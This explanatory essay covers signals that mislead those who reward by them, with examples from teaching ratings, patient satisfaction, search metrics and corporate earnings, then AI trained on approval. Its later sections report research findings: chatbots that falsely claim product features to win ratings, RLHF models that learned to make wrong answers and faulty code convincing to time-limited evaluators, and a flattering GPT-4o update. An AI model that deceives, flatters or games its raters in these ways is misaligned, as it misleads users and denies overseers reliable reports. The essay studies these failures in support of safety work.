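A quick signal can be a poor guide for principals in two ways. It can be a *weak proxy*, which has little connection with the later outcome, or a *reversed proxy*, which tends to be high when the later outcome is poor.

The difference matters when someone uses ratings to choose people. Suppose a university promotes the 10% of its lecturers whom students rate highest, and that ratings and later results both follow a bell curve. The promoted lecturers' ratings will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean (a standard deviation measures how widely figures spread around their average). Their later results will average 1.75 times the correlation between ratings and results, which can range from −1 to 1. If the correlation is 0.1, their later results will be 0.18 standard deviations above average, a small gain for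 the university. If it is −0.3, their results will be 0.53 standard deviations below average, and the university would have done better to choose at random. With that negative correlation, promoting only the top 1% would lower the results further, to 0.80 standard deviations below average.

### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

The US Air Force Academy assigns students to professors at random, and everyone who takes introductory calculus must go on to courses that build on it, including physics, statistics and aeronautics. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used these rules to compare students' ratings of their calculus professors with how the same students did later. The data cover 10,534 students between 2000 and 2007 and 421 professors across the introductory and later courses. The ratings come from 237 calculus classes.

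Random assignment rules out the usual objection to such comparisons, that keen students seek out good teachers. Professors at the academy also had little room to win approval with generous marks. Everyone teaching calculus used the same syllabus and exam, and they split the marking by question, with one professor marking a given question for every student. They did, however, receive a copy of the exam in advance.

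Carrell and West estimated each professor's "value added", meaning how much better or worse the professor's students did than their background and earlier test scores would predict. They estimated it separately for calculus and for the later courses. On both measures, a professor one standard deviation better than average raised a student's marks by only about 0.05 standard deviations, which in calculus is about 0.6% of the marks for the course.

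Students of highly rated professors did better in calculus but worse in later courses. A professor whose average rating for how effectively they helped students learn was one point higher had value added 0.54 standard deviations higher in calculus and 0.45 lower in later courses. For students' own estimates of how much they had learned, the figures were 0.59 higher and 0.47 lower. Ratings on all six questions that Carrell and West report were negatively related to later results, though three of these relationships were significant only at the 10% level. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the ratings and seventh for results in calculus.

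The harm to any one student was small. A one-point higher rating for a professor went with later marks about 0.02 standard deviations lower, and even a one-standard-deviation difference in professor quality changes marks by only 0.05 standard deviations. The finding matters more to a university that uses ratings to decide which professors to keep.

The results for calculus exams are less certain than the paper's summary suggests. Carrell and West ranked professors by value added in calculus and in later courses, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.68. But their direct estimate of how the two effects vary together was −0.0004, which implies a correlation of about −0.15, and its margin of error was wide enough to include any correlation. The model estimates both effects jointly, so errors in one may carry over into the other and exaggerate the contrast. The results for ratings use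 the same estimates. In a 2008 draft that covered all subjects, Carrell and West made a milder claim, describing ratings as "poor predictors" of later achievement.

Professors with more than three years of teaching had value added 0.79 standard deviations lower in calculus than their newer colleagues, but 0.66 higher in later courses. Newer professors may have kept closely to the exam material while experienced ones taught more broadly, which would fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a teacher's divided effort. Students drilled for an exam may also pick up poor study habits, or overestimate their ability and work less hard the following year.

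Carrell and West mention another possibility that would undermine their measure of good teaching. Students who did badly in calculus may have worked harder afterwards to repair their grades. In that case a poor teacher would get credit for the effort students made to compensate for poor teaching. Later results are closer than ratings to what a university wants, but they still need interpreting.

### Do other universities show the same reversal?

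*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2011) reports a similar test with civilian students, following 1,206 who entered Bocconi University in Milan in 1998/99. The university randomly assigned them to a class for each compulsory course, and all classes in the same degree programme sat the same exam. Braga and colleagues judged the teachers of 230 classes by their students' marks in other compulsory courses, taken in the same term or later.

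The gap between the best and worst teacher of a course averaged 0.23 standard deviations in those marks, which Braga and colleagues estimate is worth about 1.4% of a graduate's starting salary. The size of the gap depends on the estimation method, and in another version of the paper they put it at about 0.43 standard deviations.

Here too, the teachers who raised students' later marks the most received worse ratings, and those whose students did well in the teacher's own exam received better ones. Students filled in the questionnaires before the exam, so they could not have been thanking teachers for marks already received. But they may have had a good idea of the marks they would get, since teachers marked their own classes, with a coordinator checking for large discrepancies.

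Braga and colleagues report that teachers who were one standard deviation more effective received teaching-quality ratings about half a standard deviation lower. But in the same analysis, effectiveness explains only about 2% of the variation in ratings that remains after their adjustments, which would normally correspond to a drop of about 0.14 standard deviations. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the Bocconi data are better evidence that more effective teachers get lower ratings, as in the Air Force result, than that the effect is large.

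Braga and colleagues explain the reversal with a model of a student who wants good marks but dislikes work. Let m be the share of teaching that aims at real understanding, with the rest going on drill for the exam. The student's mark is

mark = m × h(e) + (1 − m) × k

where e is the student's effort, h(e) is the mark that this effort earns under real teaching, and k is the mark that drill gives everybody regardless of effort. The student chooses the effort that gives the best balance between marks and work. A small increase in m then changes the student's satisfaction in proportion to h(e) − k. Able students find effort less costly, so they work harder, earn more than k and prefer real teaching. Weaker students prefer the drill.

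If this is right, ratings should be more trustworthy in classes with many able students. In the 56 classes with the largest share of high scorers on the entrance test, the negative relationship between effectiveness and ratings was less than a third as strong as in the full sample. But it did not weaken steadily as the share of able students rose, and it showed no weakening in the top half of classes. Braga and colleagues also matched the questionnaires to weather records. Ratings of teaching quality were almost 0.9 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, when students filled in the forms on a rainy day. The forms covered the whole course and were completed before that day's lecture, so the rain can hardly have changed the teaching being rated.

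Researchers can separate good teaching from easy marking at the US Naval Academy because a committee marks a common final exam in mathematics, chemistry and physics, while each instructor has some control over the overall course grade. In *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, Insler, McQuoid and colleagues (2021) used the academy's records from 1997 to 2017 to estimate how each instructor affected final exam scores and course grades.

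Instructors who raised scores on the common exam also raised their students' grades in the next course, but instructors who gave higher course grades for the same exam performance lowered those later grades. An instructor one standard deviation more lenient lowered students' grades by about 0.08 points in the next science or mathematics course and 0.14 in other subjects. Compared with two instructors of middling leniency, two lenient instructors in a row lowered the grade in a third calculus course by 0.25 points, while two strict ones raised it by 0.32. Insler and colleagues suggest that easy grades mislead students about how much work a subject needs.

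Good exam results carried over to the next course at the Naval Academy but apparently not at the Air Force Academy. Air Force professors had an advance copy of the exam, which made drilling easier and may explain part of the difference. Lenient marking cannot explain the Air Force result, because calculus professors there had almost no control over marks. Students can evidently like an instructor whose teaching helps them less later, even when the marking is strict.

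Insler and colleagues measured student approval using the website Rate My Professors, which had profiles for 321 of the 686 instructors, with about 13 ratings each. Students of instructors with higher overall ratings did worse in the next course. However, students tended to give lower ratings to instructors they found difficult, with a correlation of −0.6. Among instructors of similar difficulty, those with higher ratings had students who did better later. Difficulty had about four times as large an effect as the overall rating.

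These opinions come from students who chose to post them, and fewer than half of the instructors had any. Still, the change of sign suggests that student approval reflects both good teaching and light work, and that a university that looks only at the total will mistake one for the other.

Not every study finds a reversal. Education Next's *First-of-its-kind study measures college instructor quality* describes college mathematics courses in which an effective instructor in an online class raised test scores by 0.14 standard deviations in the first course and 0.05 in the second, so about a third of the benefit lasted. Students' evaluations in these courses did not distinguish effective instructors from ineffective ones.

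### Are satisfied patients healthier?

Health plans in the United States use satisfaction surveys to judge doctors and set their bonuses. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) compared patients' answers with what happened to them afterwards. They used a national survey of 51,946 adults who had visited a doctor in the previous year, and had mortality records covering an average of 3.9 years for 36,428 of them. The survey measured satisfaction by asking patients how often doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and by asking for an overall score.

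The most satisfied quarter of patients died at a rate 26% higher than the least satisfied quarter (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%), after adjustment for age, income, insurance, illness, earlier use of health care and other factors. In the following year, the most satisfied patients had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission and spent 8.8% more on health care in total and 9.1% more on prescription drugs. They may have used emergency departments slightly less.

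Fenton and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism. Patients often ask for scans and drugs that will do them little or no good, doctors often agree, and patients whose doctors agree are more satisfied. The unnecessary treatment can then harm them. Doctors who want high scores may also avoid unwelcome subjects such as drinking or drug use.

Another possible explanation is that seriously ill people see their doctors more, depend on them more and think better of them. Fenton and colleagues tested this by excluding patients who described their health as poor and had three or more chronic diseases. The excess in deaths among the most satisfied patients grew to 44%. These patients also reported better physical and mental health, on average, than the others. Both findings are good reasons to take the result seriously, but a survey can miss much about how ill someone is.

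Other data fit the overtreatment explanation less well. Deaths did not rise steadily with satisfaction: the second and third quarters had death rates only 8% and 2% above the least satisfied, and neither difference was statistically significant. The physician Brenda Sirovich, in a commentary quoted in the forum post *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, was troubled that the 26% excess in deaths was far larger than the more immediate effects, such as the 12% excess in hospital admissions. Few treatments are fatal, so if extra treatment were killing people, one might expect a larger difference in treatment than in deaths.

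Other researchers objected to the method. In *Satisfied to Death*, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) suggested several methodological reasons why patients with better experiences might also have more admissions, higher costs and more deaths. According to slides from UCLA, Xu and colleagues (2014) then reanalysed the same data with the same type of statistical model, but separated deaths that good medical care can prevent from those it can't. Satisfaction had a statistically significant association only with the deaths that care could not have prevented. This would be expected if dying patients receive more attention and appreciate it.

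The reanalysis is not conclusive either. Patients in the second and third quarters by satisfaction had estimated rates of preventable death 27% and 28% higher than the least satisfied quarter, but the p-values were 0.25, so the data are too sparse to establish an effect or rule one out. Harm from unnecessary treatment might also show up among the deaths classed as unpreventable.

The medical evidence is weaker than the evidence from universities, mainly because no one randomly assigned these patients to satisfying or unsatisfying doctors. The claim that satisfaction is a weak proxy for quality has better support. Fenton and colleagues cite earlier research on vulnerable older patients, whose satisfaction had no association with the technical quality of their care, and other studies that found little or no correlation between satisfaction and standard measures of health plan quality. On present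 evidence, a hospital that promotes its best-liked doctors is probably not selecting the most dangerous ones, but it may not be selecting the best.

### Search engines and advertisements

Online companies can run experiments that hospitals can't, because they can show different versions of a page to millions of people chosen at random. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes one of the clearest examples of a reversed proxy, in which a bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people who couldn't find what they wanted searched again and the advertisements looked better next to bad results.

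Both figures were important measures of success at Bing, and a manager who relied on them would have kept the bug. Kohavi and colleagues explain the mistake by splitting the number of queries into its parts:

queries per month = queries per session × sessions per user × number of users

A session is a period of continuous searching. The company wants more sessions per user, because that means people are choosing to come back. It usually wants fewer queries per session, because more queries can mean that people are struggling. We can only infer that users would eventually have left, because no company would leave such a bug running to find out.

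In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) directly measured a slower effect at Google. People's willingness to click on search advertisements changes with the advertisements they have seen. Showing more advertisements raises revenue immediately, but people who repeatedly see poor ones learn to ignore advertisements, which the researchers call ads blindness. People who see good ones become more likely to look.

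To isolate this learning, the researchers showed two randomly chosen groups different advertisements for a long period and then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had learned. The method underestimates the learned effect because it identifies people by browser cookies, and people who delete their cookies drop out of their group. Google used the results to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements, and then halved the number of advertisements in its mobile search. The company expected to lose revenue at first and to gain it back as users responded.

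Advertising revenue gave Google some useful information. An advertisement that people click because it is relevant earns money immediately and makes them more willing to look at advertisements later. Revenue was misleading only when it came from showing more advertisements or worse ones.

### Why some signals are weak and others reversed

The same reasoning applies to student ratings. Clear explanations raise a lecturer's rating and also improve later results. An easy course raises the rating but harms later results. Sunshine raises the rating but doesn't affect what students have learned. Whether ratings are a good, weak or reversed proxy for later results depends on which of these factors differs most between the lecturers the university is comparing.

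A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that

rating = clarity + ease + weather

later result = clarity − ease

and that clarity, ease and weather vary independently of one another. The covariance of ratings and later results, which has the same sign as their correlation, is then the variance of clarity minus the variance of ease. Weather cancels out, so it can weaken the correlation but cannot reverse it. If the variances of clarity, ease and weather are 1, 0.5 and 2, the correlation is about 0.22 and ratings are a weak but usable proxy. If lecturers come to differ more in how easy they are, and the variance of ease rises to 2, the correlation becomes −0.26.

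Collecting more ratings averages out the effect of weather but not the effect of ease. Measuring ease separately does help. Insler and colleagues did this when they compared instructors of similar difficulty, and Bing could do it by separating queries per session from sessions per user.

Rewarding lecturers for high ratings can turn a weak positive correlation between ratings and learning into a negative one, because making a course easier takes less work than explaining it better. The correlation falls if only some lecturers respond to the reward, since courses then vary more in how easy they are. If all lecturers make their courses easier by the same amount, the correlation doesn't change, even though every student learns less. A principal who only checks whether highly rated agents still do better than poorly rated ones would miss that decline.

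Ratings and later results can also be negatively correlated when nothing the agent does causes it. If illness makes patients both more grateful and more likely to die, satisfaction predicts death even though a doctor who becomes kinder does no harm. A principal can therefore learn more about what to reward from the experiments at Google and Bing, which randomly assigned what users saw, than from the survey of patients.

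### Do companies sacrifice the future for this quarter's earnings?

Higher earnings usually mean that a business is doing well, so they don't generally predict worse results later. The worry, as in Stein's model, is that managers will raise current earnings by giving up something worth more later.

Many finance executives admit they would sacrifice some of their company's value for the sake of its reported earnings. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. To avoid missing an earnings target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% said they would delay a new project even if this meant a small sacrifice in value. And 78% would give up some economic value to make earnings smoother.

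Executives have little reason to invent such behaviour, so their answers are hard to dismiss. But they only said what they would do, and nobody measured what the sacrifices cost. A company that cuts advertising for one quarter may lose very little. It may also be a sound company in temporary trouble, as Aghamolla and colleagues found with research spending.

Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, compared American companies listed on the stock market with similar private ones, whose owners have less reason to care about quarterly earnings. The listed companies invested substantially less and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react most strongly to earnings news. Stein's model would predict this difference between industries. However, companies choose whether to list, and those that do may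 differ from private companies in ways that the study's matching doesn't capture.

The economist Steven Kaplan doubts that short-termism is a large problem for companies as a whole. In *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), he points out that critics have complained about it since around 1980. If they had been right, the neglected investments should have reduced corporate profits by now, but profits have remained high. Venture capital and private equity funds, which can wait longer for results, should also have earned exceptional returns by taking up the good long-term projects that listed companies turned down, but Kaplan finds no sign that they consistently have. Stock market investors have also put high values on young companies with no profits, which is difficult to explain if they care only about the next quarter.

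Kaplan's argument is strongest against the claim that short-termism has done severe and widespread damage. It is weaker against the claim that short-termism causes small losses, because profits can stay high for other reasons, such as weak competition, and a venture capital fund cannot step in when an established manufacturer postpones maintenance or trains fewer apprentices. The executives in the survey mostly described small sacrifices, so they and Kaplan could both be right.

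## What happens when AI is trained on immediate approval?

Lecturers and executives have habits and scruples that limit what they will do for a reward. AI models have fewer such limits, because developers use rewards to shape their behavior in the first place. Ought's assumption that experts care only about their scores is therefore closer to the truth for an AI model in training than for a doctor. It still isn't quite right, because models also learn a great deal from human writing before they are trained on rewards.

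### How ratings become behaviour

The standard way to train a model on approval is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It starts with a language model that can already write fluent answers. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person reads both and picks the better one. Once developers have collected thousands of these choices, they train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score. A common formula, which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, also use, converts two scores into the probability that a person will pick answer A over answer B:

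P(A) = e^(score of A) ÷ [e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)]

An answer that scores one point higher than its rival should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88% of the time.

The last step is optimisation. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying too far from the original model, so the algorithm maximises the average of

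score − β × ln(p ÷ p₀)

Here p is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, p₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the paired answers, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Someone comparing two pieces of advice about eye surgery chooses between them before any patient has acted on either, so the choice can't reflect the later outcome. The rest of training depends on that choice. Collecting more comparisons makes the reward model better at predicting what people will like when they read it, and the penalty for departing from the original model limits how much training changes the AI. Neither adds any information about what happened to the patient.

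Training on immediate approval does little harm when a reader can judge an answer on the spot. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept immediate preference as a reasonable goal for summaries, code and information retrieval, but object to it for advice about people's lives. In their example, someone keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything, and the model keeps answering that the other person is probably just busy. Each answer is comforting and may well be correct, so rating the answers one at a time would never reveal that weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation.

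### Raising the score by raising hopes

A person who rates an AI's advice has to guess how it will turn out, and the guess depends partly on what the AI has just said. Liang and colleagues argue that the AI can therefore earn a higher rating either by giving advice that leads to a better result or by making the rater expect a better result than they will get.

An answer can be valued in two ways. Its *foresight value* is the average benefit the rater expects, given what he believes after reading it. Its *hindsight value* is the average benefit across outcomes that a separate simulation produces. The simulation takes account of the user's decision, but not of what the AI said to persuade him.

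For example, suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. The shop's chatbot can offer a set whose listing doesn't give the resolution, and 30% of such sets have 8K. A suitable purchase is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know the resolution, the customer buys nothing. If it falsely claims to know that the set has 8K, the customer becomes 95% sure and buys it.

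| How the answer is valued | Honest answer, no purchase | False claim, purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight, with the customer 95% sure | 0 | 0.90 |
| Hindsight, with an accurate simulation (30%) | 0 | −0.40 |
| Hindsight, with a simulation that assumes 40% | 0 | −0.20 |
| Hindsight, with a simulation that assumes 60% | 0 | 0.20 |

Training on foresight value rewards the chatbot for the lie. An experienced rater might discount what chatbots claim, but an honest chatbot would then receive less credit than it deserves. The correction that Stein's investors make has the same drawback.

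Training on hindsight value punishes the lie even if the simulation wrongly assumes that 40% of these sets have 8K. The chatbot can still influence whether the customer buys, but nothing it says can change how the simulated purchase turns out, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it has no incentive to distort even an inaccurate forecast. In the bottom row, however, the simulation is so optimistic that a bad purchase looks good, and the chatbot still gains by lying to get the sale. The forecast must therefore be accurate enough to rank the customer's choices correctly, as well as independent of what the chatbot says.

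### Chatbots that advise customers

Liang and colleagues tested hindsight training on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each customer had one requirement and three options, which differed in price and eight other features. The chatbot could see all the details, while the customer had to ask about the features. As in the television example, choosing an unsuitable option scored −1 and choosing nothing scored 0. Choosing a suitable option scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid.

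The chatbots were small language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A 70-billion-parameter model played the customer, simulated the outcome and compared the chatbots' service, supplying 11,000 comparisons for each setting. To check that it was a fair substitute for human raters, the researchers had 30 people rate each of ten scenarios. The model's preferences matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time.

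After training on immediate ratings, one of the shopping chatbots earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average true utility of its customers' choices was −0.71, worse than buying nothing. Hindsight training lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18. In the other two settings, training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and reduced true utility, while hindsight training increased true utility.

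True utility fell to −0.71 when the chatbot kept writing new answers and receiving scores for them during training. It fell only to −0.51 with DPO, which uses a fixed set of comparisons. This fits Goodhart's law, since the method that optimized more actively for approval did more harm. The researchers also replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own, much weaker model. True utility was then 0.12 instead of 0.18, so a poor simulation still provided most of the benefit.

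The researchers then recruited 200 people for a study with ten shopping scenarios. Half of the participants used a chatbot trained by RLHF and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

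| | RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A shop that compared the two chatbots by immediate rating could not have told which was better. The difference of 0.05 in their ratings is only about a third of its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between groups this large. Participants' immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight chatbot but not for the RLHF chatbot, presumably because participants who heard the truth could judge how well they had done.

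Hindsight training can also miss false claims about options the customer didn't choose. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had two that qualified, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight wrongly said that only the $950 machine was suitable. The customer bought it, found that the racks adjusted, and had no reason to complain, because he learned nothing about the cheaper machine. Liang and colleagues also tried a version in which the simulation reveals everything about all the options, but real customers seldom get so much information.

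The larger limitation is that these were toy purchases with outcomes that a computer could look up in a table. No such table exists for a patient's eyesight in ten years' time. The mathematics of the method also shows why slow outcomes are harder. If a simulation stops after N steps, the error it introduces into a comparison between two ways of behaving is at most

γ^(N+1) × R ÷ (1 − γ)

where R is the gap between the best and worst reward possible at any one step, and γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Let R be 1. If γ is 0.9, a simulation of 50 steps misses at most 0.05 of a possible difference of 10. If γ is 0.99, as it might be for a more patient principal, the same simulation can miss 60 of a possible 100. Someone who cares about the distant future therefore needs a much longer simulation, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple one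 may not capture complicated chains of cause and effect.

### Wrong answers that look right

Training on approval can go wrong even when results aren't delayed, if raters lack the time or skill to check whether an answer is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. The researchers already knew which answers were correct, and they paid evaluators more for correct judgements.

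RLHF raised evaluators' approval of the model's work by 9.4 percentage points for the reading questions and 14.3 for the programs, but the work hardly improved. Evaluators accepted 70% of wrong answers to the reading questions, up from 47% before RLHF, and 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. They made more mistakes on the programs written after RLHF even though they spent slightly longer on them and tested them slightly more.

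The models had become better at producing convincing errors. Before RLHF, a model arguing for a wrong answer might contradict itself or make up irrelevant evidence, but afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more persuasive. Its faulty programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, a program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluators devised but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but often failed the evaluators' first test. Training reinforces whatever raters approve, so all of this can happen without any intention to deceive.

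The programming result depends partly on how Wen and colleagues designed the reward. They rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people tend to check programs with about two simple tests of their own. This reward matched the evaluators' judgements almost as well as those judgements matched each other. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model's answers became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem, not the training method.

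The models were also small, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. But finding such errors automatically may be difficult. A technique that reads a model's internal activity had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this study.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

Researchers call flattery and unjustified agreement by an AI model *sycophancy*. The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

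OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Thumbs-down ratings are often useful because they usually mean something has gone wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

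OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Its checks before release didn't include a test for sycophancy, and its other automated tests looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The trial measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, so it was unlikely to reveal the harm that training on those ratings had caused. Bing's managers would have made a similar mistake if they had relied on the number of queries.

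The update combined several changes, including one to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so it was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had given a simpler explanation, that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI was also fortunate that the flattery was so obvious that people noticed it within days. A change that harmed users over several years might have passed the same tests without anyone noticing the harm.

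### Conversations that users rate highly and sometimes regret

User ratings of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that might weaken people's own judgement. In some, the assistant confirmed a user's false beliefs, such as that relatives and government agencies were spying on him. In others, it told users whether their partner was a bad person, or wrote personal messages that they sent word for word.

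Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. Severe risks of the other two kinds were even rarer. Most users actively asked for verdicts and scripts, and they usually accepted what they got.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that the user had acted on the assistant's moral verdict or sent a message it had written. Some of these users wrote that the message "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

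Part of the drop in ratings follows from how the researchers identified these cases, so the difference between foresight and hindsight ratings can't explain all of it. They often recognised harm by a user's expression of regret, and users who express regret are unlikely to leave a thumbs-up. The ratings also come only from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

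However, users who had adopted false beliefs continued to give high ratings, even when they seemed to have acted on those beliefs. Most still believed what the assistant had confirmed, so asking them again a month later might have produced the same ratings. A hindsight rating is useful only if the person has found out what went wrong before giving it.

Sharma and colleagues also examined whether a reward model would encourage such answers. They wrote 360 requests designed to lead a model to take over the user's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select the best one. The share of harmful answers changed little when there were more to select from. This reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, was therefore less biased than the users' ratings would suggest, but it didn't correct the problem.

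### Do people benefit from an AI they like?

The chatbot studies measured a purchase or a correct answer. Several recent trials have randomly assigned people to different kinds or amounts of AI use to examine slower effects, such as changes in loneliness and wellbeing.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less friendly and personal. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, people found the versions that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided one. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A developer who relied on the first conversation would have overestimated the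 lasting appeal of a friendly manner by more than a factor of two.

People still became more attached to the friendly versions. They felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month while their sense of being understood declined. They didn't find the friendly versions any more helpful, and four weeks of conversation didn't measurably improve their psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones tended to behave more like the friendly versions. Moderately friendly versions were the most popular in the trial, so commercial models may have been moving towards the manner people like best at first.

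A month may be too short for benefits to appear, and the trial doesn't show that friendly models harm most people. Other trials point in a similar direction. Anderson and colleagues cite one by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice, but their wellbeing didn't improve. They also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic models make people more dependent on AI and less inclined to act considerately towards others.

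Some effects of using AI may be unrelated to the quality of its answers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. They paid half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely, saw more people in person, and spent about as much time working as before. Some reported asking friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. A user might reasonably give every ChatGPT answer a thumbs-up without realising that each had replaced a short conversation with a colleague.

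The effect on loneliness was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the researchers found no effect on mood or broader wellbeing during the two weeks. Participants also knew which group they were in, and this may have influenced how they described their social lives. The researchers didn't ask them how much they liked ChatGPT's answers, so the only evidence of approval is that all of them had been using it for at least 15 minutes a day.

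People can also like an AI that is good for them. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial, run at several institutions, of Flourish, an app designed to improve wellbeing. Participants had to use the app twice a week but used it about three and a half days a week on average, and their resilience and sense of belonging improved relative to a control group. The trial doesn't show which features were responsible, but it does show that frequent use isn't in itself a sign of harm. A developer would therefore need to measure wellbeing separately to know whether a product helps or harms its users.

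### What developers have changed

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release, to give more weight to expert testers' opinions, and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to stop a launch even when user trials look good. In its first statement, it had said it would change how it uses feedback in order to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Better tests directly address the April 2025 failure, but they can only catch problems that somebody has thought to look for.

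Developers also rely less on raw ratings than they used to. Sharma and colleagues note that companies now often train models on examples generated from written principles, although human feedback remains central. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models but has not disappeared. Over the same period, from late 2024 to late 2025, conversations that might weaken users' judgement made up a growing share of the conversations users rated. The company can't tell whether this happened because the models changed, the users changed, or users chose different conversations to rate.

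Anderson and colleagues want developers to go further and offer at least one version of their assistants that is trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks with them or challenges them, and could overrule it at any time. Critics can object that this invites a company to decide what is good for its customers, and that following people's lives closely enough to measure their wellbeing threatens their privacy. Making the version optional partly answers the first objection, but Anderson and colleagues admit that a company can still steer people by how it presents the options.

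OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it teaches models to apply the document's principles partly by using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it would base further tests on the document. Written principles can require behavior that users don't always reward, such as honest disagreement. But OpenAI released the flattering update in April 2025 even though the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Training a model on written principles also requires a person or another model to judge whether an answer follows them, and a judge who sees only the conversation has to guess at the consequences, as the original raters did.

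## Will AI widen the gap between what is measured and what is wanted?

A developer who trains a chatbot on quick ratings may end up with one that flatters people. Christiano (2019) argues in *What failure looks like* that a preference for what is easy to measure could eventually decide the course of a whole society.

His main example is an election. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search it for an action that will win his vote. Neither method helps Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because the consequences will take years to arrive and he will never see what the other result would have led to. Helping him decide requires understanding why one choice would turn out better than another.

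Christiano gives several similar examples. A police force can reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing any, and an adviser can make a client feel less uncertain without telling him anything he didn't know.

### The argument in steps

Christiano's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure easily and soon. Other goals require an understanding of why an action will turn out well.
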